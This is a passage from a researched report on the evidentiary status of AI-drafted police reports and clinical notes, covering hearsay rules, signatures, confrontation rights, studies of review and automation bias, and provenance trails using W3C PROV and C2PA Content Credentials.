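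The federal rules committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output. Furman argues in the committee's May report that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This seems a weak objection to Bellin's proposal, because nobody cross-examines the absent clerk behind an ordinary business record either. The hearsay exceptions are meant to identify when a court can manage without cross-examination.

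A better objection is that the exceptions assume a human speaker. Pace Haub Law's advocacy blog gives the example of excited utterances, an exception that relies on shock leaving a person no time to invent a story, and software can't be shocked. Kilpatrick's *Authenticity on Trial*, a law firm's summary of a May 2026 panel that included two Georgia judges, finds the business-records exception hard to apply for similar reasons when an algorithm makes the judgement that the parties dispute. If AI output became hearsay and no exception fitted it, courts would have to exclude accurate summaries along with bad ones, or rewrite the exceptions as well.

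The same panel summary still concludes that the existing rules are probably sufficient if judges apply them more rigorously. It cites a framework by Paul Grimm, Maura Grossman and Kevin Brady. eDiscovery Today's *Decision Tree for Evaluating AI-Generated Evidence* (2026) describes the framework as a step-by-step guide to the current federal rules. The Justice Department's representative similarly told the committee in May that judges can already require experts and other information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

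On the other side, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agrees with the American Civil Liberties Union that a new rule is not premature. At the same meeting she distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents from the output of an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. Roth argues more broadly in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that parties lack good ways to challenge any source whose flaws cross-examination can't expose, including absent human speakers. Of the 59 written public comments on the original Rule 707 that arrived by the deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

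The claim entry would probably fall outside Rule 707 because it only summarizes a conversation. Even without an amendment, a court could protect the claimant by treating the entry as the insurer's own assertion, since the insurer chose the tool, controlled its instructions and put the result in its file. The insurer would then have to satisfy Rule 803(6), so it would need somebody who had heard the call or checked the entry against the recording.

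That approach would also bind the insurer when an entry favors the claimant. If the tool had written "Handler confirmed that the ceiling is covered", the claimant could offer the entry as the insurer's own statement without having to prove that the tool was reliable.

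## Does a signature make machine-drafted words the signer's own?

People have long signed words that somebody else wrote. Lawyers draft affidavits for clients, secretaries compose letters for employers, and police officers in England usually write out a witness's statement for the witness to sign. On one view, the origin of a sentence stops mattering once a responsible person signs it. The street-stop officer was there, read "The man reached into his waistband", and signed it. If the sentence is false, she has to answer for it, just as she would if a typist had misheard her.

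The law supports much of this argument, but the argument assumes that somebody will question her about the sentence, that she checked it before signing, and that the draft had not already changed the memory she checked it against.

### Adopting somebody else's words

Adoption means accepting another person's words as one's own. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), a lawyer can use a statement against a party who showed that he "adopted or believed" it, and a signature is one of the clearest ways to show that. The Jencks Act of 1957 requires federal prosecutors to hand over a witness's earlier statements once the witness has testified. It covers written statements that the witness "signed or otherwise adopted or approved". When Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, it added "or adopted by the witness" to Rule 803(5) to match the Jencks Act.

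Signing a machine-drafted sentence makes the signer responsible for it, but doesn't give her knowledge she lacked. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of a contract she had signed without reading. That makes some sense for a contract, because the signature creates the obligation. But a police report describes an event, and Federal Rule of Evidence 602 lets an ordinary witness testify only about things she knows personally. If the draft says a man put his hand inside his clothing and the officer didn't see it, signing the report doesn't give her personal knowledge of it.

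The human drafters also differ from a language model. A typist copies words. A lawyer or police officer who composes a statement has heard the witness speak, and a court can usually ask the drafter what the witness said. Nobody can question a template, but readers can often recognise its wording because the same sentences appear in report after report. The model generated a sentence specific to this stop, and neither the officer nor Axon can explain why it produced the word "into".

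Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, has tried using software instead of an officer to write witness statements. According to the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, the first version used the audio of video interviews with domestic-abuse victims to produce documents that included witness statements. The evaluators, Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird, found that the software sometimes invented content and that its statements were harder to read than the average officer's. A victim who signs such a statement has to find any invented content herself.

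Some prosecutors don't think a signature is enough. Green (2025) warns in *AI Generated Police Reports*, a brief for prosecutors, that AI drafting may dilute accountability in law enforcement. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has told police not to write narratives with AI at all.

### If the officer has forgotten the stop

A trial may take place a year or more after the stop, when the officer remembers little of it. Rule 612 covers writings used to refresh a witness's memory, no matter who wrote them. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1946 that "a song, a scent, a photograph" might revive a memory, and so might a statement known to be false. The witness is then supposed to testify from her revived memory, and the document itself isn't the evidence.

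The opposing lawyer can inspect whatever she used on the stand, question her about it and introduce the relevant parts. If she used it before testifying, the judge decides whether fairness requires giving the lawyer the same access. This rule would give the man's lawyer the signed report, which he already has, but not the machine draft unless she looked at that too.

If rereading the report doesn't help, the prosecutor can try to have it read to the jury as recorded recollection under Rule 803(5), but only the defence can introduce it as an exhibit. The hardest condition to meet is that the report accurately reflects what she knew.

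Because she has forgotten the stop, she can't confirm "into" from memory. She can usually say only that she always reads her reports carefully before signing. Less depended on that claim when officers wrote their own reports, since an officer had to think "into" to type it. If she left a machine-written sentence unchanged, the claim that it reflects her knowledge depends entirely on how carefully she read it that day. The best evidence of that might be a log showing whether she had the draft open for 40 seconds or 40 minutes.

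### The right to question witnesses

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives a criminal defendant the right to face the witnesses against him. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless the person who made it testifies. They can also use the statement if that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

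In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine. The analysts didn't appear, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the defendant had a right to question them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested the drugs had left the laboratory, so the state called a colleague who gave his own opinion based on her notes. The Court held that her notes supported his opinion only if they were true, so the state was in effect using them as proof. It sent the case back to the Arizona courts to consider whether the notes were testimonial.

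These decisions would probably stop a prosecutor from calling the officer's sergeant to present her report in her place. They help the man less if the officer testifies. His lawyer could argue that she resembles the second analyst in *Smith*, because by repeating "into" she passes on a conclusion she didn't reach. But the missing source in *Smith* was a person. In *Washington*, the blood-test case, the Fourth Circuit held that the machines' results were not any person's statement, so the clause didn't entitle the driver to question the technicians. A court following that reasoning would probably not give the man's lawyer a right to question anyone at Axon.

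The officer doesn't need to remember much to satisfy the Confrontation Clause. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison counsellor with a serious head injury had identified his attacker to the FBI, but by the trial he couldn't remember seeing who hit him. The Supreme Court held that the defendant's chance to cross-examine him was enough. An officer who says only that she signed the report and always checks her reports would presumably satisfy the clause too, though the defence lawyer could still argue to the jury that her testimony deserves little weight.

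### Cross-examination with and without the draft

If the department never saved the draft, the man's lawyer has the recording and the signed report. He plays the officer's words, "he's reaching for his waist," and asks why her report puts the hand inside the waistband. She can answer, perhaps truthfully, that the hand went in just after she spoke and that she had more time to be precise when she wrote the report. She will admit using Draft One because the log shows it, but if he asks whether the software wrote the sentence about the waistband, she may not know. EFF expects police agencies to keep enough data for an officer to tell a judge which parts of a report AI wrote.

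With the draft, the lawyer can show her the sentence before she edited it. The program works from sound, so it could not have detected where the hand went. If the log also shows that she added no notes, and nobody else on the recording mentions the waistband, she can't say that "into" came from her, only that she read the word and it matched her memory. He can then ask whether she noticed the difference between "for" and "into" at the time.

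The draft would also show the two sentences she deleted. If one was "The man said he was getting his phone," the recording would contain the remark too, but only the draft would show that she read it in her report and took it out.

The prosecutor might want the draft just as much. If she changed "He refused to give his name" to "He did not give his name", she was reading closely enough to correct the software in the man's favour. A jury might reasonably infer that she would have corrected "into" as well if it had been wrong.

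Rule 613 covers impeaching a witness with her earlier statements, which means attacking her credibility by showing that she once said something different. The officer's remark to the camera is such a statement, but a machine-written sentence that she deleted is not, because she rejected it. Under California's law on these reports, a draft also isn't the officer's official statement. The lawyer would have to offer the deleted sentence for another purpose, such as showing how she prepared the report.

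Most defendants never get to question the officer at trial, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, makes this central to his criticism of AI-assisted police reports. Prosecutors rely on the report to decide on charges, and judges rely on it to decide whether to hold someone before trial. It also shapes the plea offer, particularly in minor cases where nobody investigates much further.

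Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* takes its title from Ferguson's phrase for grounds for suspicion written with a model's help. He worries that a model may fill gaps in the facts or the law with whatever police reports usually contain, and asks how a lawyer can cross-examine a document that AI generated. His criticism is a legal argument and doesn't measure how often models fill gaps this way. Officers also use stock phrases without AI, and those pass through plea bargaining unquestioned too. Criminal Legal News advises defence lawyers to presume that any narrative touched by AI is unreliable until they have traced every assertion to its source. That presumption seems too strong for whole reports, and nobody can trace the assertions without the transcript.

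### How carefully do people check drafts?

The randomised trial that the California committee cited measured only time, not how officers reviewed their drafts. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One or to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. In an analysis that limited the influence of a few extremely long reports, the AI group was about 2% faster, with a margin of error of roughly 20% either way. The timing covered the whole report, including data entry for each person and item of property, so it could have hidden a small saving on the narrative. The software ran on GPT-4, which is now very old.

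Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up the time saved by generating them, and that officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. This was an official's impression, not a controlled comparison. If it is right, careful review works against the main reason for buying the software, which is to save time. Manchester dropped the program too, according to Techdirt.

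Supervisors are supposed to be a second check. In a later experiment, Adams and his colleagues gave 92 supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The supervisors averaged about 22 years of approving reports, but they couldn't identify the AI-assisted ones any better than by tossing a coin. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, and the ACLU quotes Adams' estimate that the gap would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

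The accuracy result is fairly weak. It was one of six ratings, its p-value was 0.038, and the overall quality scores did not differ. The supervisors had not seen the incidents, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed. It is more worrying that they rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved about 22% of each kind.

Studies of clinical notes have measured how much doctors edit AI drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 of their own AI drafts. The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In separate data from the software company on 960 notes, the doctors had changed a median of 9% of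 the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

Doctors who left a note unedited may still have read it, since they found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors, which is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone. The study doesn't report whether any of the serious errors remained in the final notes.

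*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used AI for documentation at least weekly said they checked about 70% of its outputs line by line, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it (a correlation of −0.31). People probably overstate how carefully they check, so the real figure may be lower than 70%. The survey also can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who check less don't discover reasons for distrust.

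The number of errors a signer could miss depends heavily on the standard used to count them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had two AI models try to refute each suspected error in the resulting 565 drafts. They confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the drafts, including physical examinations that the software described after telephone calls. When they rechecked a sample of the suspected errors with the same model but different instructions, they confirmed 9.3% under a strict standard and 79% under a lenient one.

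Fox and colleagues also cite a software company's study of 385 consultations, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have counted things that clinicians would sensibly ignore. Likewise, a clinician who signs a note without correcting it may have missed errors or sensibly ignored them.

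Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

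An officer reviewing a report has an advantage over those radiologists, because she was at the scene and doesn't have to interpret an ambiguous image. But she may likewise get many good drafts from the software before a bad one. The effect of wrong AI feedback varies a lot between studies. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, it reduced accuracy by only 4.8% overall and 9.6% among students, while correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4%.

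Some clinicians do make substantial corrections. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often revised names, doses and details of tests. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who adds such expressions is correcting the kind of mistake in the street stop, where the draft is more definite than the evidence.

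More editing doesn't always improve a record, however. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes from simulated consultations, some by an AI system and some by human clinicians. The doctors believed there was a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnosis or treatment plan.

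### Can a draft change what the signer remembers?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who read or hear false details after an event may later remember them as part of it. If this happens when an officer reads her machine-drafted report, her memory is no longer an independent check on the text. The ACLU (2024) raised this problem in a white paper opposing police use of the software.

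In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, particularly among those who identified strongly with the police.

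The experiment also tested two safeguards: asking participants to look actively for errors and showing them the body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls them "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, says they gave "partial protection". Even partial protection makes the ACLU's more recent claim that memory contamination is not even theoretically solvable look too pessimistic. But an officer can't watch the footage if her account lets her read transcripts but not play recordings, as may be the case under Draft One's default permissions.

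The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there should remember it better. She may also read her draft within an hour or two, before she has forgotten much. The risk is probably greater when she rereads the signed report before trial, months later. "Into" could then feel like something she remembers seeing, and she could sincerely testify to it. Rule 612 is based on the assumption that a document revives a memory, but the witness may be unable to tell whether she is remembering a detail or learning it from the document. None of these experiments tested whether writing a few lines from memory before opening the draft would protect her.

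### Are unaided records any better?

People make plenty of mistakes without AI. The supervisors in Adams' experiment rejected nearly four in five of the conventional reports too. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports a double-blind study in which Draft One narratives scored better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon was testing its own product, and accuracy wasn't among the five measures. Still, the software plausibly writes more clearly than a tired officer at the end of a shift.

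The evidence on the quality of AI-written clinical notes is mixed. The review *For the record* finds that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, that reviewers often prefer them, and that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. Fox and colleagues cite a software company's comparison, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of doctors' own notes on the same visits. They also cite an independent comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which the human notes scored higher on every measure.

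A reviewed machine draft may therefore be, on average, about as reliable as a report the officer wrote alone. That would be a good argument against automatically excluding AI-drafted reports, but it wouldn't help the man's lawyer decide whether to question the officer's eyesight or the software's wording in this particular report.

None of the police studies measured how many of the software's errors remain after an officer signs, or whether having to sign makes officers check more carefully. Most departments couldn't find out for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that about three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff. A direct test would compare the machine draft, the signed report and the footage of the same incident, but a department that uses Draft One's default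 settings doesn't keep the machine draft.

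## What must a trail record to separate machine text from human text?

Saving the machine draft would be a start, but the simplest form of disclosure is a printed label. California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires a police report written with AI to name each program the police used and to state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." In the street stop, the man's lawyer would learn from this label that the department used drafting software, but not whether the software or the officer wrote the word "into".

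The same label would appear on a report that a model wrote entirely and on one in which it wrote a single line. It would also appear on the street-stop report if the officer had typed the waistband sentence herself and taken only the opening from the model. Since the label would appear either way, it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about who wrote "into". If a department drafts every report with software, the label doesn't distinguish one report from another either. It also gives readers as much reason to doubt the officer's own sentences as the model's.

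Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, similarly complains that disclosures in general usually cover whether a writer used AI but rarely how or where, or how anyone reviewed the result. Xexéo proposes describing AI's part in a document down to the paragraph. That is still too coarse for a ten-sentence police report, which may be a single paragraph.

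### Five origins for a span

A trail that works span by span needs a short list of possible origins. Five cover nearly everything in a signed report:

- Typed by a person: she enters the words herself, by keyboard or dictation.
- Machine-written and kept: a model generates the words and nobody changes them.
- Machine-written and edited by a person: a model generates the passage and someone changes part of it.
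- Person-written and reworked by a machine: someone writes the passage and software corrects, shortens, translates or rephrases it.
- Copied from a source: the words already existed somewhere else, such as a remark on the recording or an address in the dispatch log.

The third and fourth origins both mix human and machine words, but a lawyer would ask different questions about them. If the officer edited the model's sentence, he would ask whether she noticed the parts she left alone. If software reworked her sentence, he would ask whether it changed her meaning. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the writing histories that a detector can't identify from the finished text.

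The trail also has to record where the wording came from separately from where the facts came from. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for scientific peer reviews, attributing each insight to a human, an AI system or both, because a model working on a reviewer's notes may preserve some of her points, extend others and add new ones. In the police report, the model may have worded "I asked him for his name", but the question is on the recording. Each span therefore needs two entries, one for who or what produced the words and one for the source that supports them. For "into", the first entry is the model and the second is empty because no source supports the word.

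Asking the officer later is a poor substitute for a trail. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people misremembered, after one week, whether ideas and text had come from them or from AI. Their accuracy fell most when they had mixed their own work with the AI's.

### What the trail should capture

Nine items would let someone reconstruct how the report came to read as it does.

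- The source recording and its hash. Everyone who checks the report needs to start from the same file, and the hash lets them confirm that they have it.
- The transcript, exactly as the model received it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a mistake began with the speech recogniser or with the language model.
- The model's name, version and settings. A lawyer needs these to find out whether anyone tested that version and what faults they found.
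- The instructions, the report template and any notes the officer supplied. An instruction to describe every movement towards a possible weapon, for example, might explain the waistband sentence.
- The machine draft, word for word. If the officer asked for several drafts, the trail should keep them all.
- Each edit, with its author and time. This includes deletions, a supervisor's changes, and changes by other software such as a grammar checker.
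- The warnings on screen. If the program marked a sentence as missing from the transcript and the officer dismissed the warning, her decision to keep the sentence means something different.
- The approval. The trail should identify the exact version she signed, how long she had it open and whether she played the recording.
- The export. Copying the text into another system breaks its link to the draft, so the trail should record where the text went and a hash of what left.

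Research software already captures much of this. Reactant, Xiao's system for writing with AI agents, saves each request word for word, along with the model's name, hashes of the files the model used, and the document before and after the change. Humanly, Zhu and colleagues' writing platform, also saves the rules and AI settings that applied during each session. Apart from the recording, nearly all of this is text, which for one short report would probably take up less space than a photograph.

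### The ten sentences

Suppose the department keeps all nine items for the street stop. The log records that the officer supplied no notes, opened the draft at 22:41 and signed it at 22:52. The table lists the ten sentences she signed, with audio times in minutes and seconds from the start of the recording.

| | Signed sentence | Origin | Source moment in the audio | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
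| 1 | I stopped a man outside the pharmacy on Mill Street. | Machine-written and kept | 0:04, officer speaking to dispatch | None |
| 2 | I asked him what he was doing there. | Machine-written and kept | 0:11, officer's question | None |
| 3 | He said, "I'm waiting for my sister." | Machine-written and kept, with the quoted words copied from the transcript | 0:14, the man | None |
| 4 | I asked him for his name. | Machine-written and kept | 0:18, officer's question | None |
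| 5 | He did not give his name. | Machine-written and edited | 0:20, the man: "Why do you need that?" | Officer, 22:43, changed "refused to" to "did not" |
| 6 | He was wearing a loose grey jacket. | Machine-written and edited | None | Officer, 22:44, filled a gap the model had left for his clothing |
| 7 | The street light above us was out. | Typed by a person | None | Officer, 22:45 |
| 8 | His jacket concealed his right hand. | Person-written and reworked by a machine | None | Officer, 22:46, then a writing assistant, 22:47 |
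| 9 | The man reached into his waistband. | Machine-written and kept | 0:31, officer: "he's reaching for his waist" | None |
| 10 | I told him to show me his hands, and then I searched him. | Machine-written and kept | 0:35 and 0:52, officer | None |

The trail would list the two deleted sentences separately. The first, "Dispatch reported a loud party on Oak Avenue", came from the officer's radio and had nothing to do with the stop. The second, "The man said he was getting his phone", came from 0:33, and she deleted it at 22:48.

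The trail confirms that the language model introduced the word "into". The transcript has "reaching for his waist", the officer supplied no notes, and the draft already contains the whole waistband sentence.

For sentence 8, the officer first typed "I couldn't see his right hand because of his jacket", and the writing assistant changed this to "His jacket concealed his right hand", which sounds a little more as if the man was hiding something. The only thing she wrote about his hands without the model's draft is that she couldn't see one of them, so the lawyer would certainly ask how she knew that hand went into his waistband.

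She may have a good answer, since the man had two hands. The prosecutor could also point out that she probably read the waistband sentence, because she typed the sentence before it and deleted the one after it.

The trail should record whether a program or a person made each link to the audio, because links chosen by software are also machine output and may be wrong. The link for sentence 9 only shows the lawyer where to listen, and doesn't mean that the recording supports the sentence.

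### Comparing the draft with the signed report

A department that kept both the draft and the signed text could work out most of the table by comparing them, even without a log of edits. A comparison program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then counts any other words in the signed text as added and any other words in the draft as deleted.

To find the sequence, the program fills in a grid. If L(i, j) is the length of the longest shared sequence in the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the signed text, then:

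L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1, if word i of the draft is the same as word j of the signed text

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1), if it isn't

For sentence 5, the program compares "He refused to give his name" with "He did not give his name". Each has six words, and their longest shared sequence is four words ("He", "give", "his", "name"), so the officer deleted "refused to" and added "did not". In the waistband sentence, all six words match.

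Common words cause some false matches. A "his" that the officer typed might match a "his" from a sentence she deleted, so the program should ignore very short matches. A sentence she moved will look like a deletion and an addition unless the program also searches for moved text.

Two saved versions can't always show how one became the other. Xiao points out that correcting a word can leave the same before and after texts as deleting it and then writing a replacement. Reactant therefore requires the AI agent to declare which old words became which new ones, and a separate program checks that the declaration fits the saved versions. The check can't confirm that the declaration is accurate.

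Comparison has a more serious problem with retyped text. Suppose the officer generates two drafts and the system keeps only the second. If she retypes a sentence from the first, the comparison finds no match and the keystroke log shows her typing, so both wrongly indicate that she wrote it. Keeping every draft solves this. Comparison can also make the opposite mistake if she types "I asked him for his name" on her own and it happens to match the draft. When the keystroke log and the comparison disagree, the trail should show both findings.

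Heavy paraphrase is harder to handle. If she rewrote the waistband sentence as "The man put his hand inside the front of his trousers", the longest shared sequence would be "the", "man" and "his". A word comparison would attribute everything important in the sentence to her, although the model supplied the claim that the hand went inside his clothing. A second language model could compare meanings instead, but its output would also need checking. The saved draft is still useful because a human reader would see the connection at once.

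Text from an outside chatbot can't be checked by comparison because there is no draft to compare it with. The officer in *R v Gibson* used Copilot this way, and only his prompt revealed what he had asked for. If an officer pastes such text into the editing window, the log can show a paste from an unknown source. If she reads it off her phone and types it in, the log shows only typing. "Typed by a person" must therefore mean only that a person entered the words, whoever or whatever composed them.

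### Editors that track authorship

Logging changes as they happen avoids much of this guesswork, and several writing tools now do it. Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay the writing session. HaLLMark, a research system from 2024, links prompts to the text the writer adopted from them, and separates help with editing from help with generating text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an editor that logged each request for a suggestion, whether the writer accepted the suggestion, and the text inserted, to estimate how much of the final draft came from AI.

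Zhu and colleagues used public documentation to compare Humanly with seven other products, including ones from Grammarly and Turnitin. All eight offered replay and some count of who wrote what. In a small check in June 2026, they generated text with the AI assistant in GPTZero's browser extension, and GPTZero's own detector rated it as human. A log of the assistant's insertions would have shown that the text was machine-written.

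Humanly also has a detector for software that operates the keyboard, based on typing rhythm and editing behaviour. In a test, it flagged 17 of 20 sessions in which an AI agent did the typing and none of 17 in which a person did. With so few human sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 16%. The detector also can't identify the officer who copies from her phone, because she is typing the text herself. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can transcribe or dictate AI text from another source, and that Humanly can record that someone left the window but not where they went.

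Xiao tracked the introduction of his paper through 62 saved states. One was the starting text, and AI operations that Reactant had recorded produced 38. The other 23 contained changes made outside the system, perhaps by hand or by pasting, so for more than a third of the states, the trail does not record how the text changed.

Nobody has tested these tools on police reports or clinical notes. Three of Xiao's academic colleagues used Reactant for four months, and one traced a puzzling passage to a vague instruction that had also led the agent to change another file. Xiao reports this as an example of use and ran no controlled comparison. Police software would have one advantage over these tools, since the vendor controls both the model and the editing window and could record every change the officer makes there.

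### Why not run the model again?

A department that deletes the draft cannot rely on regenerating it from the recording. One reason is that language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability. Suppose a draft has 15 places where the most likely word has an 80% chance of being chosen. A second run would choose the most likely word in all 15 places only 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). A word's presence in the second draft would therefore not show that it was in the first.

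Turning off the randomness, as Axon says it does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which supposedly deterministic runs still varied in wording and accuracy. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how the hardware divides the work. When two words are almost tied, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the choice affects every word that follows.

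*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences across several graphics processors and models. They were negligible for words with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A toss-up between "into" and "for" would fall in the second group, so the disputed words are likely to be among the least reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also cites evidence that runs diverge more as the output gets longer.

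The system also changes. The drafts in the Manchester trial came from GPT-4, and a lawyer regenerating one now would need that exact version, which the provider may have retired. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that commercial providers also alter their systems without notice, and advises researchers to archive the raw outputs. Axon can also revise its instructions, and a newer speech recogniser might produce a different transcript, in which case the re-run would be a new report by a different system.

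Repeated runs can help explain an error. If an expert ran the same model 200 times on the saved transcript and instructions, and "into" appeared in 150 of the drafts, the lawyer could argue that the software tends to make this error when given these words. But only the stored draft can prove that the model made it that night.

### One sentence in a standard vocabulary

If each vendor designs its own log, a court will need a different expert for each product. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives software a common way to describe provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a recording or a sentence. An activity, such as transcribing or editing, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

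In a simplified form of PROV's notation, the history of the waistband sentence would look like this, with "draft9" for the model's sentence and "final9" for the one the officer signed:

```
used(transcribing, recording)
wasGeneratedBy(transcript, transcribing)
used(drafting, transcript)
used(drafting, instructions)
wasGeneratedBy(draft9, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, model)
used(reviewing, draft9)
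wasGeneratedBy(final9, reviewing)
wasDerivedFrom(final9, draft9)
wasAssociatedWith(reviewing, officer)
wasAttributedTo(final9, officer)
```

Anyone can trace the sentence back from the officer's review to the model's draft, the transcript and the recording. The draft and reviewed versions have identical words, but they are separate entities because she approved only one of them. PROV can also represent the deleted sentence about the phone as an entity that the reviewing activity invalidated.

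W3C's *PROV Primer* allows an agent to be a person, an organisation or software. This suits the street stop better than the archival roles, which only people and legal entities can hold. A PROV record can list the model as the agent that drafted the sentence and still attribute the signed sentence to the officer.

The standard doesn't determine who is right, though. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for writing such records, two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both can be valid PROV. For example, the department could attribute sentence 9 to the officer while a defence expert attributes it to the model. PROV also doesn't require any particular level of detail, so a department could file a single statement that the officer wrote the report, and the file would be valid.

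### Content Credentials

Another standard, Content Credentials from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches provenance to the document itself. A program writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file, such as which tool created it and what edits followed. The program adds a hash of the file and signs the manifest, so anyone can later detect a change to either.

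The standard began with images and video, but since November 2023 it has been able to refer to ranges of text in structured formats such as Word and PDF. Version 2.3, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), includes a sample entry that marks a paragraph of a Word file as "AI assistant edited content". Another sample picks out a short run of characters in a PDF, so a program could mark the single word "into". The guidance for implementers also covers a model's inputs, such as a prompt, and a police system could list the transcript and Axon's instructions in the same way.

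Content Credentials are less suited to recording who made each change. In January 2024 C2PA removed the standard fields that identified people, and the signer is now the software or hardware that made the manifest. A vendor could add its own field for the officer's name. The standard's "humanEntry" label means that a person entered the provenance statement, not that a person wrote the text. C2PA recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, at events such as creation or export, so the edits between 22:41 and 22:52 would need their own log.

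Plain text is the hardest case, and it is what remains when an officer copies a report between systems. Version 2.3 introduced a way to hide the manifest in the text as invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally adjust how the preceding character looks. The method uses one selector for each possible byte value and puts the encoded manifest after the last visible word. Encypher, a company that helped write the text specification and sells related services, says in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* that the characters survive copying and pasting.

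They would survive only if the officer copied the end of the report and the receiving system kept characters it couldn't display. Draft One lets officers copy short pieces of a draft, and a sentence copied from the middle wouldn't include the manifest. If she copied everything and then changed one word, the hash would no longer match, and the lawyer would know that somebody had changed the text but not which word.

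Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, conclude that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules, though they think it is unlikely to interfere with searching. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another implementation, C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other kind of embedding is feasible.

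C2PA's guidance suggests storing manifests separately when a format such as plain text can't hold them. Separate storage is probably the better choice for a police department. The department could file the manifest and the full editing log beside the signed report, under the same case number and linked by a hash. If anyone changed the report, the hash would no longer match, but a lawyer could still open the log.

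## How can a court trust the trail itself?

A full log of the street stop would settle most of the lawyer's questions about "into", provided nobody had changed the log. The department that keeps it has a side in the case, and someone could edit one line to hide the sentence the officer deleted about the man's phone. Police already face a similar problem whenever they seize something and must prove months later that nobody swapped it.

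### From evidence bags to files

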